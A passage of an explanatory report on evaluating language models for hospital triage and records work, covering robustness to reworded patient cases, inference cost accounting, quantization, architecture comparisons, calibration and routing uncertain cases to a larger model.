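Rewriting a case might change its medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of change, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but only 1.3 for MedGemma. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but their stability partly results from how the researchers selected these cases.

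Changes in format can affect people more than models. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that medical students recommended fewer tests and more care at home after reading AI-written summaries or conversations instead of the original cases. The models' recommendations did not shift in this way. A hospital that uses a model to summarize messages should therefore also check how the summaries affect its staff's decisions.

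### The AI-MASLD stress test

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) developed a test called AI-MASLD, named after a liver disease. They wrote 40 cases for each of six kinds of change: irrelevant details, everyday language, contradictions between the patient's account and the medical findings, emotional language, events told out of order, and different demographic details. Seven models answered a clean and a changed version of each case, and another language model graded the replies.

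On the clean cases, the models found 92.5% to 95.0% of the relevant facts on average. Their accuracy in picking out the most urgent problem did not differ significantly (P = 0.12). Shen and colleagues then measured how well the models extracted information when the text contained irrelevant details. Their index is

recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of relevant facts that the model found, and purity is the share of its stated facts that were relevant. A longer reply lowers the index. The table shows the index and the flip rates for everyday language and contradictions. The last column shows how many of the 40 contradiction cases each model got right.

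| Model | Index with irrelevant details | Flip rate, everyday language | Flip rate, contradictions | Correct, clean → changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.98 | 5.1% | 27.3% | 33 → 29 |
| DeepSeek | 4.76 | 5.1% | 5.9% | 34 → 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.53 | 5.1% | 10.3% | 39 → 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.01 | 5.1% | 15.0% | 40 → 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, 4-bit | 1.06 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 38 → 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 21.1% | 27.3% | 33 → 26 |
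| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 0.64 | 29.4% | 50.0% | 28 → 20 |

The highest index is 7.8 times the lowest. The quantized model, 4-bit Qwen3-32B, had the lowest flip rates but also a very low index. Shen and colleagues conclude that its answers were stable only because it extracted too little information to react to the changes.

The model's answers don't support that explanation. It got 39 of 40 cases right with everyday language and 37 of 40 with contradictions, which would be hard to do without extracting the important facts. Its index was also low on the clean cases, at 2.67 versus about 5.1 for GPT-5. All the models had similar recall on those cases, so the gap there must come mostly from irrelevant statements or longer replies.

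The published formula for the index also can't produce the reported values. Recall and purity can't exceed 1, so a 100-token reply can score at most 0.5 and a one-token reply at most 3.3. The 7.8-fold spread is hard to interpret without knowing how the values were calculated.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of quantization, because it compares the 4-bit Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-Max, a different and larger model. Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing Qwen3-8B on practice cases from a triage handbook, where its accuracy was 68.9% in 16-bit precision and 43.1% in 4-bit. Quantization can therefore seriously degrade a model, but in their test an ordinary accuracy score was enough to reveal the problem.

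Comparing Qwen3-8B with its medically fine-tuned version is fairer because they have the same architecture and size. The fine-tuned version was less stable in the contradiction test, changing 14 of its 28 initially correct answers, compared with 9 of 33 for the original. A difference this large would still arise by chance about 11% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The fine-tuned model also did worse on the clean versions of the questions, so accuracy alone would have given some warning. One fine-tuned model can't show that medical fine-tuning generally reduces robustness.

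Flip rates need to be read alongside accuracy. DeepSeek, for example, got two contradiction cases wrong that it had previously got right, but it corrected six others, so its accuracy rose. The contradictions may also have added new medical information, which could make some changed answers reasonable. With only 40 cases per test, all written by clinicians at one institution, small differences between models mean little.

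### Patients' own words

Exam questions describe patients in a clinician's language. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 US medical exam cases in three ways. One version kept the clinical style. The other two were patients' accounts, one framed by money and work problems and the other by family, tradition and metaphor. An automated check confirmed that each version kept the original facts, and three physicians found no missing or altered facts in a sample of 300.

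All 12 models in the study were most accurate with the clinical style, averaging 63.5%, compared with 54.6% for the second version and 53.1% for the third. In one dementia case, most models picked the right diagnosis from the clinical version. When a reworded version had the patient mention not seeing "phantoms or spirits", most chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by about as much as that of smaller models. The models had only 3 to 24 billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently.

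The patients' versions were more than twice as long and often contained extra details, but neither length nor the amount of added medical content explained the gap. In 84 cases the patients' version included the whole original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version. Singh and colleagues can't attribute the whole effect to wording, because they used a higher temperature to generate the patients' versions. The physicians also rated these versions as less realistic, and no members of the communities concerned reviewed them.

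The researchers tried several remedies on the 11 models that could follow the necessary instructions:

| Method | Accuracy, clinical style | Accuracy, patients' versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 points |
| Told to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
| Both of these | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
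| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |
| Fill in a structured form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |

When the case was rewritten first, the gap halved and the models became more accurate on the patients' versions. The structured form narrowed the gap about as much, but only because accuracy fell further on the clinical version than on the others. A hospital comparing only the gap would see little difference between the two methods.

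Rewriting can also introduce errors. After rewriting, 34% of the patients' versions gave an exact age that the patient hadn't stated, typically about eight years off. Some also contained invented vital signs, test results or doses, so staff would need to see the original message next to the rewritten one.

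## Inference cost and how to count it

Rewriting every patient message before sorting it means running a model twice and paying for both runs. Inference cost has several parts:

- the tokens a model reads and writes, which vendors price separately
- the delay before an answer arrives, in a typical case and in the slowest ones
- the memory that the weights and the text take up
- electricity
- the hardware that a hospital buys or rents
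- the time staff spend checking outputs

A vendor's token price already covers memory, electricity and hardware, so a buyer shouldn't count them again.

### Paying by the token or by the hour

Suppose a vendor charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. For each message, the invented clinic's model B reads 2,000 tokens, including its instructions, and generates 5:

2,000 × $0.000001 + 5 × $0.000005 = $0.002025

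That is about $2 per 1,000 messages. Model C reads the same text but generates 3,000 reasoning tokens before its answer, which brings its cost to about $17. Model A runs on a server the clinic already owns, at $0.10 per 1,000 messages. (All of these figures are invented.)

Vendors may charge for reasoning tokens that the user never sees. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano averaged 272 output tokens per query, of which 206 were hidden reasoning. Tokenizers also differ. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B used about 23% fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5 Flash for the same prompts.

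Measuring confidence can multiply the cost of inference. If the clinic samples ten replies to each message to see how often they agree, B costs $20 per 1,000 messages and C costs $170. Sharma and colleagues reduced a similar computing load by training a small network to approximate the results of their repeated simulations. The network takes 18 microseconds per case, but training it still requires running the simulations.

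A GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models) rented at $2 an hour costs $48 a day, however few messages arrive.

| Messages per day | Rented GPU, cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|
| 100 | $480 |
| 1,000 | $48 |
| 2,800 | $17 |
| 24,000 | $2 |

The GPU therefore becomes cheaper than paying per token for C above about 2,800 messages a day, and for B above about 24,000. At 2,800 messages a day, C would have to generate an average of about 100 tokens per second on the GPU, and more at busy times because patients don't send messages at an even rate.

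Published costs often leave out the time that hardware sits idle. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* puts Llama 3 70B at under $0.0017 per clinical prediction, compared with up to $0.014 for GPT-4o. The Llama figure is the price of renting two GPUs, under $3 an hour for the pair, multiplied by the time each prediction takes, under two seconds. A hospital that rented the GPUs all day at $3 an hour to make 100 predictions would pay $0.72 for each, far more than GPT-4o would cost.

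The same problem affects hardware that a hospital owns. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) calculate the cost per token by dividing a server's cost per second by the tokens it generates per second. Their eight-GPU server costs about $1 million over five years, or roughly $23 an hour, including power, cooling and maintenance. They work for Lenovo, which sells servers, but warn that a vendor's interface may be the better choice for a hospital with low or uneven demand. A much smaller server can be enough for some work. *Intelligent documentation in medical education* estimates that a university server with one GPU costs $0.35 an hour, although its figures for purchase price, electricity and overhead come to about $0.31.

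### Long records: attention and state-space models

While a transformer generates text, it stores two vectors for every earlier token in every layer, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Mitra, Karami and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context*, give its size as

memory = requests at once × tokens × layers × vector length × 2 × bytes per number

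For a model with 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up about half a megabyte per token. A 2,000-token message needs about 1 GB, and a 100,000-token patient record needs about 52 GB. Many newer models share some of the cached vectors within a layer, which makes the cache several times smaller, but it still grows with every token.

A state-space model keeps a fixed-size summary instead. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares the two designs in models that generate text in blocks. As the token count grew from 64 to 256,000, memory use rose from 6.5 to 82 GB with attention but stayed at 7.5 GB with Mamba, the state-space model. Below about 16,000 tokens, the two differed little in speed or memory.

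Mitra and colleagues tested small models on a consumer GPU. Transformers were up to 1.9 times faster on inputs below 8,000 tokens, while state-space models were up to four times faster at around 57,000. At that length the transformer used 1,492 joules and the state-space model used 370. But Mamba-2, a state-space model, scored 36.3% on MMLU, compared with 61.1% for a transformer of similar size. A hybrid model, Falcon-H1, may be a better compromise. It began answering after 2.95 seconds, compared with 8.24 for the transformer, and scored slightly higher on two other accuracy tests.

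*Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues, 2026) found that Mamba had an advantage at much shorter text lengths. On artificial therapy transcripts cut to 4,096 tokens, Mamba was 10.7 times faster than a transformer, which ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens. The software probably explains much of Mamba's advantage here. The transformer had only 50 million parameters, and its memory use grew with the square of the text's length, which suggests that the software stored a full table of attention weights. Mitra and colleagues used FlashAttention, a common method that avoids storing this table.

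### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models on real records

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured cost and accuracy on the same task. It tested 14 open-weight models offline on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening or treatment. The longest records had almost 27,000 tokens. The table shows five of the models in 16-bit precision.

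| Model | Accuracy | Peak memory | Delay, fastest to slowest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3% | 148 GB | 1.2–19.7 s |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 94.8% | 148 GB | 18.7–153.3 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture-of-experts) | 95.1% | 62 GB | 2.7–8.9 s |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.7% | 72 GB | 0.7–16.6 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1% | 15 GB | 0.2–2.7 s |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It still needs about as much memory as Gemma, because the server has to hold all the experts. Its slowest answer took about half as long as Gemma's slowest, but its fastest took almost four times as long as Gemma's fastest, so the number of active parameters is only a rough guide to delay.

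The reasoning model was about eight times slower than Llama-3.1-70B on its slowest question, and no more accurate. It usually generated only about 300 reasoning tokens, a tenth as many as the invented clinic's model C. Most of the questions asked for facts in the record, and reasoning may help more with other tasks. Wani and colleagues found that reasoning was most worthwhile in mathematics and programming, where each step depends on the last, and least worthwhile in tests of recall. Sorting messages could fall anywhere between these, so the clinic should test C with reasoning on and off, if the model allows it.

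### Energy, and the number of calls per case

Encoders can require very little energy and time to run. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* describes a small classifier that separates patients' clinical questions from casual conversation. It used 2.23 milliwatt-hours and 0.10 seconds per message, while an 8-billion-parameter decoder on the same hardware used 168 milliwatt-hours and 8.5 seconds per reply. However, the decoder was writing small talk, so the 75-fold energy gap reflects the task and the model's size as well as its architecture. The classifier made 7 errors in 400 messages, compared with 6 for GPT-4o and none for Gemini.

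Electricity is a small expense for a single clinic. At $0.19 per kilowatt-hour, 1,000 replies from the decoder would use about three cents of electricity. The expense can add up when a task needs many calls per case. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* reports that Llama3-70B used 12.2 watt-hours to check 100 notes for one concept, such as a symptom, nearly seven times as much as the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers prompted the models about one concept at a time, so checking 100 notes for all 109 concepts in their main results would take the 70B model about 1.3 kilowatt-hours.

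Answering several questions in one call can change which model is faster. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) compares a generative model with Clef, which is built on that model and answers every question about a case at once. On one set of radiology reports with many questions each, Clef took 1.48 seconds per report and the generative model took 4.24 seconds. The generative model was faster on tasks with a single question, although the two ran on different serving software. A buyer should therefore compare models by the cost of a whole case.

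### What quantization saves

A model's weights need (number of parameters × bits per parameter) / 8 bytes of memory. Rasmussen and Qin give about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The same model needs about half as much at 8 bits and a quarter as much at 4 bits.

The money quantization saves depends on whether the smaller model fits on cheaper hardware. In the Finnish study, 4-bit precision reduced Llama-3.1-70B's peak memory from 148 to 54 GB, so the model would fit on one 80 GB GPU instead of two. At $2 per GPU-hour, that saves $48 a day. Quantizing the weights doesn't shrink the KV cache, though. The gap in memory use between the least and most demanding questions was about 15 GB at both precisions.

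Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1%, and some models lost more. Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 94.9% to 84.6% at 4 bits. At 8 bits, Llama-3.1-70B scored only 65.1%, far below its 4-bit result, so the quantization method or software probably caused the drop, not just the lower precision.

Quantization usually increases speed by less than it reduces memory. In a comparison by Mitra and colleagues, quantizing a small state-space model made its weights 3.5 times smaller but token generation only 1.5 times faster. Quantization can also let a hospital run a model without a GPU. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter clinical model running in 4-bit precision on ordinary CPUs. The faster machine took 18 seconds to produce the first token and then generated 2.36 tokens per second, so a 300-token summary would take about two and a half minutes. That could work for summaries generated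 overnight, but not for a nurse waiting for an answer.

### Why published delays and prices may not apply

For a single request, the delay is roughly

time to first token + (output tokens × time per token)

Inference time depends on the server. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* reports that Llama-3.3-70B took 23 seconds per note on a cloud platform and 691 seconds on a single A100 GPU. An A100 has at most 80 GB of memory and the model's weights need about 140 GB at 16 bits, so the software may have spent most of the 691 seconds moving weights in and out of GPU memory. The paper lists the model's cost as "Free", but at $2 an hour, 691 seconds of GPU time would cost 38 cents, compared with the 1.5 cents it reports for GPT-4o.

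Some published times are averages over a batch. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) runs 16 requests at once and divides the total time by the number of cases, and notes that the result is not the time one request takes. If 16 requests all finish after 8 seconds, the average is half a second per case, but every user has waited 8 seconds.

Timing a single request can also understate how long a whole case takes. *Intelligent Documentation in Medical Education* (2026), the preprint of the study with the university server, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku took an average of 1.97 seconds, and at most 5, to check a report for one procedure. Checking for all 39 procedures one after another would take about 77 seconds. A clinic should time whole cases on its own server at its busiest hour, and record both the median time and the time within which 95% of cases finish.

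Inference prices change quickly. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Part of the drop came from customers switching to cheaper models, but vendors also cut prices, by 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* notes that batch processing, which suits work that can wait, costs substantially less than immediate answers.

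Even current list prices can misrank models by actual cost, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study in which the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. A clinic that records its token counts can recalculate the cost whenever prices change.

### Cost per acceptable result

A model with cheap inference may cost more overall if it is often wrong. *KlinikeBench* (2026), which tests models as clinicians with a simulated patient, reports each model's inference cost and success rate. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures, and the final column adds an invented cost of $10 per failure.

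| Model | Price per task | Success rate | Price per success | Expected cost per task if a failure costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | 7.5% | $0.27 | $9.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.09 | 18.9% | $0.48 | $8.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | 28.8% | $0.69 | $7.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.30 | 29.4% | $1.02 | $7.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.09 | 24.3% | $4.49 | $8.66 |

Luna has the lowest price per success but fails more than nine times out of ten. Dividing price by success rate is only appropriate if failures are harmless and the clinic can spot them for free and try again. If a failure costs more than about $1.11, Opus 5.5 is better than either of the cheaper models. Opus 5 is better than Opus 5.5 only if a failure costs more than about $17, and the difference in their success rates could be due to chance.

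*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models on difficult mathematics questions by assigning a dollar cost to errors and to waiting for answers. Reasoning models gave better value than other models once an error cost more than $0.20. When waiting also cost up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the better choice only if an error cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, the threshold was $100.

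The next table adds the cost of inference to the hypothetical clinic's earlier error costs, which were $10 for each missed urgent message and $1 of a nurse's time for each false alarm.

| Model | Inference | False alarms | Missed urgent messages | Total per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | $60 | $200 | $260 |
| B | $2 | $25 | $450 | $477 |
| C | $17 | $25 | $350 | $392 |

Inference makes up less than 5% of each total. C costs $15 more to run than B but misses 10 fewer urgent messages, so it is the better of the two if a missed message costs more than $1.50. A is the cheapest to run and also has the lowest total. If both kinds of error cost $1, the totals would be $80 for A, $72 for B and $77 for C, and B would beat C only because its inference is cheaper.

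Checking free text costs more because the reviewer has to compare it with the source. In the Finnish study, 2.9% of the best model's answers contained clinically significant errors. At that rate, 1,000 answers would include 29 with such errors, and staff would have to check every answer against the patient's record to find them. At two minutes per answer and $60 an hour, that would cost $2,000, many times the cost of the tokens.

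The comparison should also include models that aren't language models. Liu and colleagues predicted which patients sent home from an emergency department would return within nine days and need admission. At one medical centre, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.746, against 0.723 for a conventional model. Gemini needed about 17,600 tokens and 1.4 seconds per patient, while the conventional model took about a millisecond. (The paper's summary gives 56,300 tokens, but that figure is the total for four separate runs.) At the clinic's invented prices, the tokens would cost at least $18 per 1,000 patients. At the other centre, logistic regression scored 0.799 and the best language model 0.789, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the second hospital would have paid for the tokens without getting better predictions.

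## What the evidence attributes to architecture

In the invented clinic, A is the cheapest candidate to run, has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) and misses the fewest urgent messages. It is also the only encoder. If its design explains these results, the clinic can expect similar results from another encoder. If they arose because a developer fine-tuned A on labelled messages, fine-tuning B might bring the same benefit.

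It is hard to tell which, because two checkpoints can differ in many ways besides architecture:

- size
- pretraining data and objective (what the model learned to predict)
- post-training and fine-tuning
- the prompt
- how software turns the output into an answer and a confidence

Some factors other than architecture can change a ranking on their own. Rasmussen and Qin's Mistral checkpoints all had the same architecture, but changing the scoring rule reversed the calibration ranking of two of them. Qwen3-8B and its medically fine-tuned version also share an architecture, but the fine-tuned version changed more of its answers in the stress test by Shen and colleagues.

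### A controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would train two models with different architectures from scratch on the same text, with the same number of parameters and the same amount of training. They would then fine-tune both on the same labelled cases, compute confidence in the same way and test both on the same patients. They would repeat the experiment with several random seeds, because two training runs of one design can give different results, and at several sizes, because an advantage at 100 million parameters may disappear at 10 billion.

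"The same size" is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, because its computation depends on the number of parameters it uses per token, while its memory use depends on the total number. A fair test would include two ordinary models, one matched on parameters used per token and the other on total parameters.

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) came close to this design. They trained pairs of models, each with one encoder and one decoder, at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and on the same data of up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models in a pair differed only in attention pattern and training objective.

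The encoders were better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders at generating text. A 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The decoder still scored lower after the team trained it on another 50 billion tokens to fill in hidden tokens, as encoders do.

This is good evidence that design affects classification in small models, though it can't separate the effect of attention from that of the training objective. The team based its recipe on ModernBERT, an existing encoder, and that choice could have put the decoders at a disadvantage. But the decoders beat Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 models of similar size, so any disadvantage was probably small.

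*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared encoder-decoder and decoder-only models at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models made better use of computing power during pretraining. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoders did as well or better on a range of tasks and were substantially more efficient at inference. A buyer who considers only encoder-only and decoder-only models could therefore miss a useful option. However, both teams trained on general text, and the studies of clinical tasks are less well controlled.

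### Encoders and decoders on clinical tasks

Ravichandran and colleagues turned vital signs and test results into text, added them to the clinical notes and fine-tuned one encoder and several decoders on the combined text. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. A model no better than chance has an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each urgency level, so rare levels count as much as common ones.

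| Task and measure | ModernBERT (encoder) | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen (decoder) | Other decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Death in hospital, AUPRC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Transplant failure, AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Transplant failure, AUPRC | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40–0.47 |
| Ambulance triage, macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.51–0.53 |

The encoder, ModernBERT, matched the best decoder at predicting death and nearly matched it at predicting transplant failure, but did worse at triage. The decoder's advantage in triage came from the free text. With only the ambulance crews' short notes, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen scored 0.51 and ModernBERT 0.42. With only the measurements, ModernBERT led 0.43 to 0.39.

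Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that decoders handle terse notes better because they were trained on much larger and more varied text. If so, the cause is the training data, not the architecture. Model size could also explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen has 8 billion parameters, at least 20 times as many as ModernBERT, whose larger version has 395 million. The study also doesn't measure calibration, fairness or cost, so a hospital can't use it to tell which model gives more trustworthy probabilities or how much the smaller one would save.

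Calibration was a main concern of Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, a study of biomedical encoders that choose from a fixed list of answers. Deka fine-tuned the encoders on eight kinds of task, such as spotting drug interactions and checking health claims, and prompted two large decoders without any fine-tuning. The accuracy scores below are adjusted for guessing. With K options, the score is

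(accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, shown here as 100. ECE covers the eight familiar tasks, after temperature scaling for every model.

| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Hospital notes | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-PubMedBERT (fine-tuned encoder) | 70.2 | 31.0 | 20.0 | 0.038 |
| Laya-large (fine-tuned encoder) | 75.0 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 0.043 |
| Gemma-4-31B (prompted decoder) | 65.7 | 52.6 | 83.4 | 0.091 |
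| Qwen3.8-27B (prompted decoder) | 57.4 | 46.2 | 81.6 | 0.085 |

The encoders were more accurate and better calibrated on the familiar tasks, but they had trained on those tasks and the decoders had not. On new tasks and hospital notes the decoders did much better, but they are more than 60 times the size of Laya-large. Training also accounts for some of that gap. A version of S-PubMedBERT's score on hospital notes rose to 55.2 when Deka added hospital examples to the model's training.

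Encoders with the same architecture could also score very differently. PubMedBERT scored 67.3 on the familiar tasks, while MedCPT-Query, a version trained further on PubMed searches, scored 17.9. The output layer distinguished the options by the vectors at special marker tokens, and in MedCPT-Query those vectors were identical within each input. With a different output layer, PubMedBERT scored 66.9 and MedCPT-Query scored 60.4. A hospital that had tried MedCPT-Query only with the first output layer might have wrongly concluded that encoders don't suit the task.

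The output layer affected robustness as well. Shuffling the order of the options changed 15.7% of S-PubMedBERT's answers with the first output layer and 0.3% with the second. But the second output layer was less accurate, particularly on new tasks.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A hospital can use both a small encoder and a large decoder by running the encoder on every case and passing those with the lowest-confidence predictions to the decoder. This is called routing. It resembles referring uncertain cases to a clinician, except that they go to another model.

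Deka tested this by sending Gemma the 20% of questions on which an encoder was least confident. The figures are average scores across the familiar and new tasks.

| Encoder | Encoder alone | With 20% sent to Gemma | Gemma alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-PubMedBERT | 59.5 | 68.4 | 62.1 |
| Laya-large | 64.3 | 69.1 | 62.1 |

Each pair did better than either of its members, so the models must have got partly different questions wrong. The weaker encoder gained more from pairing and ended up almost level with the stronger one. A hospital planning to use routing may therefore not need the best available encoder.

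The size of the gain depends on the mix of tasks. The encoders had trained on eight of the eleven tasks in the average. A hospital that mostly asked new kinds of questions would probably have to send far more than 20% of them to the decoder. Deka also measured the gain on the test set itself and did not validate a confidence threshold for real use. Several encoders were poorly calibrated on the new tasks, so a rule such as "send anything below 80% confidence to the decoder" could miss many unfamiliar cases that the encoder gets wrong.

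The invented clinic could send C the 200 messages on which A's confidence was lower. A would handle the other 800, with 32 errors. If C got 94% of its 200 right, as it does overall, the pair would make 44 errors, compared with 80 for A alone and 60 for C alone. Inference would cost $3.50 per 1,000 messages, compared with $17 for C alone.

However, messages that A classifies with low confidence are probably harder than average for C too. The pair makes fewer errors than C alone only if C makes fewer than 28 errors on those 200 messages, an accuracy above 86%. Routing also can't correct A's 32 confident errors, because those messages don't go to C. If most of those errors are missed emergencies, the clinic would do better to route by the probability that a message is urgent, sending C any message that A classifies as routine unless that probability is very low.

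### Transformers and Mamba

The best-controlled medical comparison here uses coded records, not free text. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (Dippel, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained six architectures from scratch on data from 42,820 Swedish patients with a first hospital diagnosis of heart failure. Each record was a sequence of codes for diagnoses, vital signs, test results, drugs and procedures, cut to the latest 512 tokens. The models predicted death and clinical instability in the year after discharge. Clinical instability meant an unplanned readmission lasting at least 48 hours that met certain criteria.

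| Model | Parameters (millions) | Instability, AUPRC | Death, AUPRC | Instability, Brier | Death, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (encoder) | 24.1 | 0.535 | 0.540 | 0.225 | 0.151 |
| ModernBERT (encoder) | 32.2 | 0.534 | 0.557 | 0.223 | 0.148 |
| XLNet (transformer) | 28.4 | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.224 | 0.148 |
| Llama (decoder) | 34.4 | 0.555 | 0.574 | 0.219 | 0.146 |
| Mamba (state-space) | 25.5 | 0.543 | 0.559 | 0.223 | 0.148 |
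| Mamba-2 (state-space) | 26.6 | 0.542 | 0.572 | 0.221 | 0.147 |
| Always state the base rate | – | 0.397 | 0.248 | 0.239 | 0.187 |

(The last row is calculated from how common each outcome was.)

Llama came first on all four measures, but its lead over Mamba-2 was tiny for death, where the 95% confidence intervals for AUPRC were 0.550 to 0.599 for Llama and 0.547 to 0.596 for Mamba-2. The ranking also depended on how the researchers prepared the data, so it is weak evidence about architecture. When they sorted each kind of measurement into five ranges instead of the usual ten, Mamba led for instability (0.552, against 0.547 for Llama) and Mamba-2 led for death (0.566, against 0.563).

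Llama's lead over the two encoders is larger, but the encoders learned to fill in hidden codes, whereas Llama and both Mamba versions learned to predict the next code. Dippel and colleagues credit the next-code objective. Size can't explain the lead, because a Mamba model with 3.3 million parameters also beat the full-sized BERT on both outcomes.

This result appears to conflict with Weller and colleagues' finding that encoders classify better. The amount of data may explain the difference. The encoders learned from only the 15% of codes hidden at a time, while the other objective trains a model on every code. That could matter a great deal with about 33,000 training patients and much less with 2 trillion tokens of text. All six models also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some designs better than others.

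The study can't show which design is best calibrated, because the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination. It also barely tested Mamba's main advantage, the low computation needed for long inputs, since half of the patients had 153 recorded events or fewer. Dippel and colleagues cite earlier work on health records in which Mamba did worse than newer transformers at about 1,000 tokens but held up better beyond 4,000. Even on the short records, Mamba needed 28% fewer arithmetic operations than Llama, though it was also the smaller model.

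Performance stayed broadly similar when models trained on four hospitals were tested on two others. In a separate test within single hospitals, XGBoost, a conventional model, tended to outperform the neural networks where there were few patients. For a small hospital training its own model, the amount of data may therefore matter more than the choice between attention and state-space layers.

### Mixture-of-experts and calibration

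*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every open model in the top fifty of a popular chatbot leaderboard used a mixture-of-experts design. A hospital comparing large open-weight models will therefore often be choosing between mixture-of-experts models.

The standard router gives each expert a score and picks the highest-scoring few. Li and Wicker replaced this router in ten layers of each model with one that treats the scores as uncertain. The new router draws 35 random variations of the scores, averages the resulting probabilities and picks the experts. They trained only the new parts and froze all other weights, so any change in the results comes from the routing. The table shows the results on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions.

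| Model | Accuracy, standard router | Accuracy, new router | ECE, standard router | ECE, new router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-MoE | 55.0% | 49.4% | 0.183 | 0.022 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 54.2% | 49.0% | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 58.2% | 56.2% | 0.212 | 0.038 |

Calibration error fell by more than 80% in all three models, but accuracy also fell, by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The paper's claim that the method improves calibration without degrading accuracy is roughly true for its general science questions but not for these medical ones. Li and Wicker also did not compare the new router with ordinary temperature scaling of the final answer, which might have removed much of the error without changing any answers.

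On 500 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread over ten bins would have an ECE of around 0.05 by chance. The new router's ECE was only 0.022, so its confidences were probably bunched together, which would make them less useful for identifying wrong answers.

The new router may be more useful for recognising unfamiliar questions. After the researchers tuned Granite-MoE on elementary science, the uncertainty in its router's scores separated medical questions from science questions with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for the standard router's best signal. A hospital could use such a signal to decide which cases to send to a person or a larger model, which would take about 1% more computation.

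The study shows that calibration can vary greatly within one architecture, so a hospital shouldn't expect all mixture-of-experts models to be equally overconfident. The study included no ordinary models, so we can't tell from it whether mixture-of-experts models are better or worse calibrated than ordinary ones.

### When accuracy and fairness favour different designs

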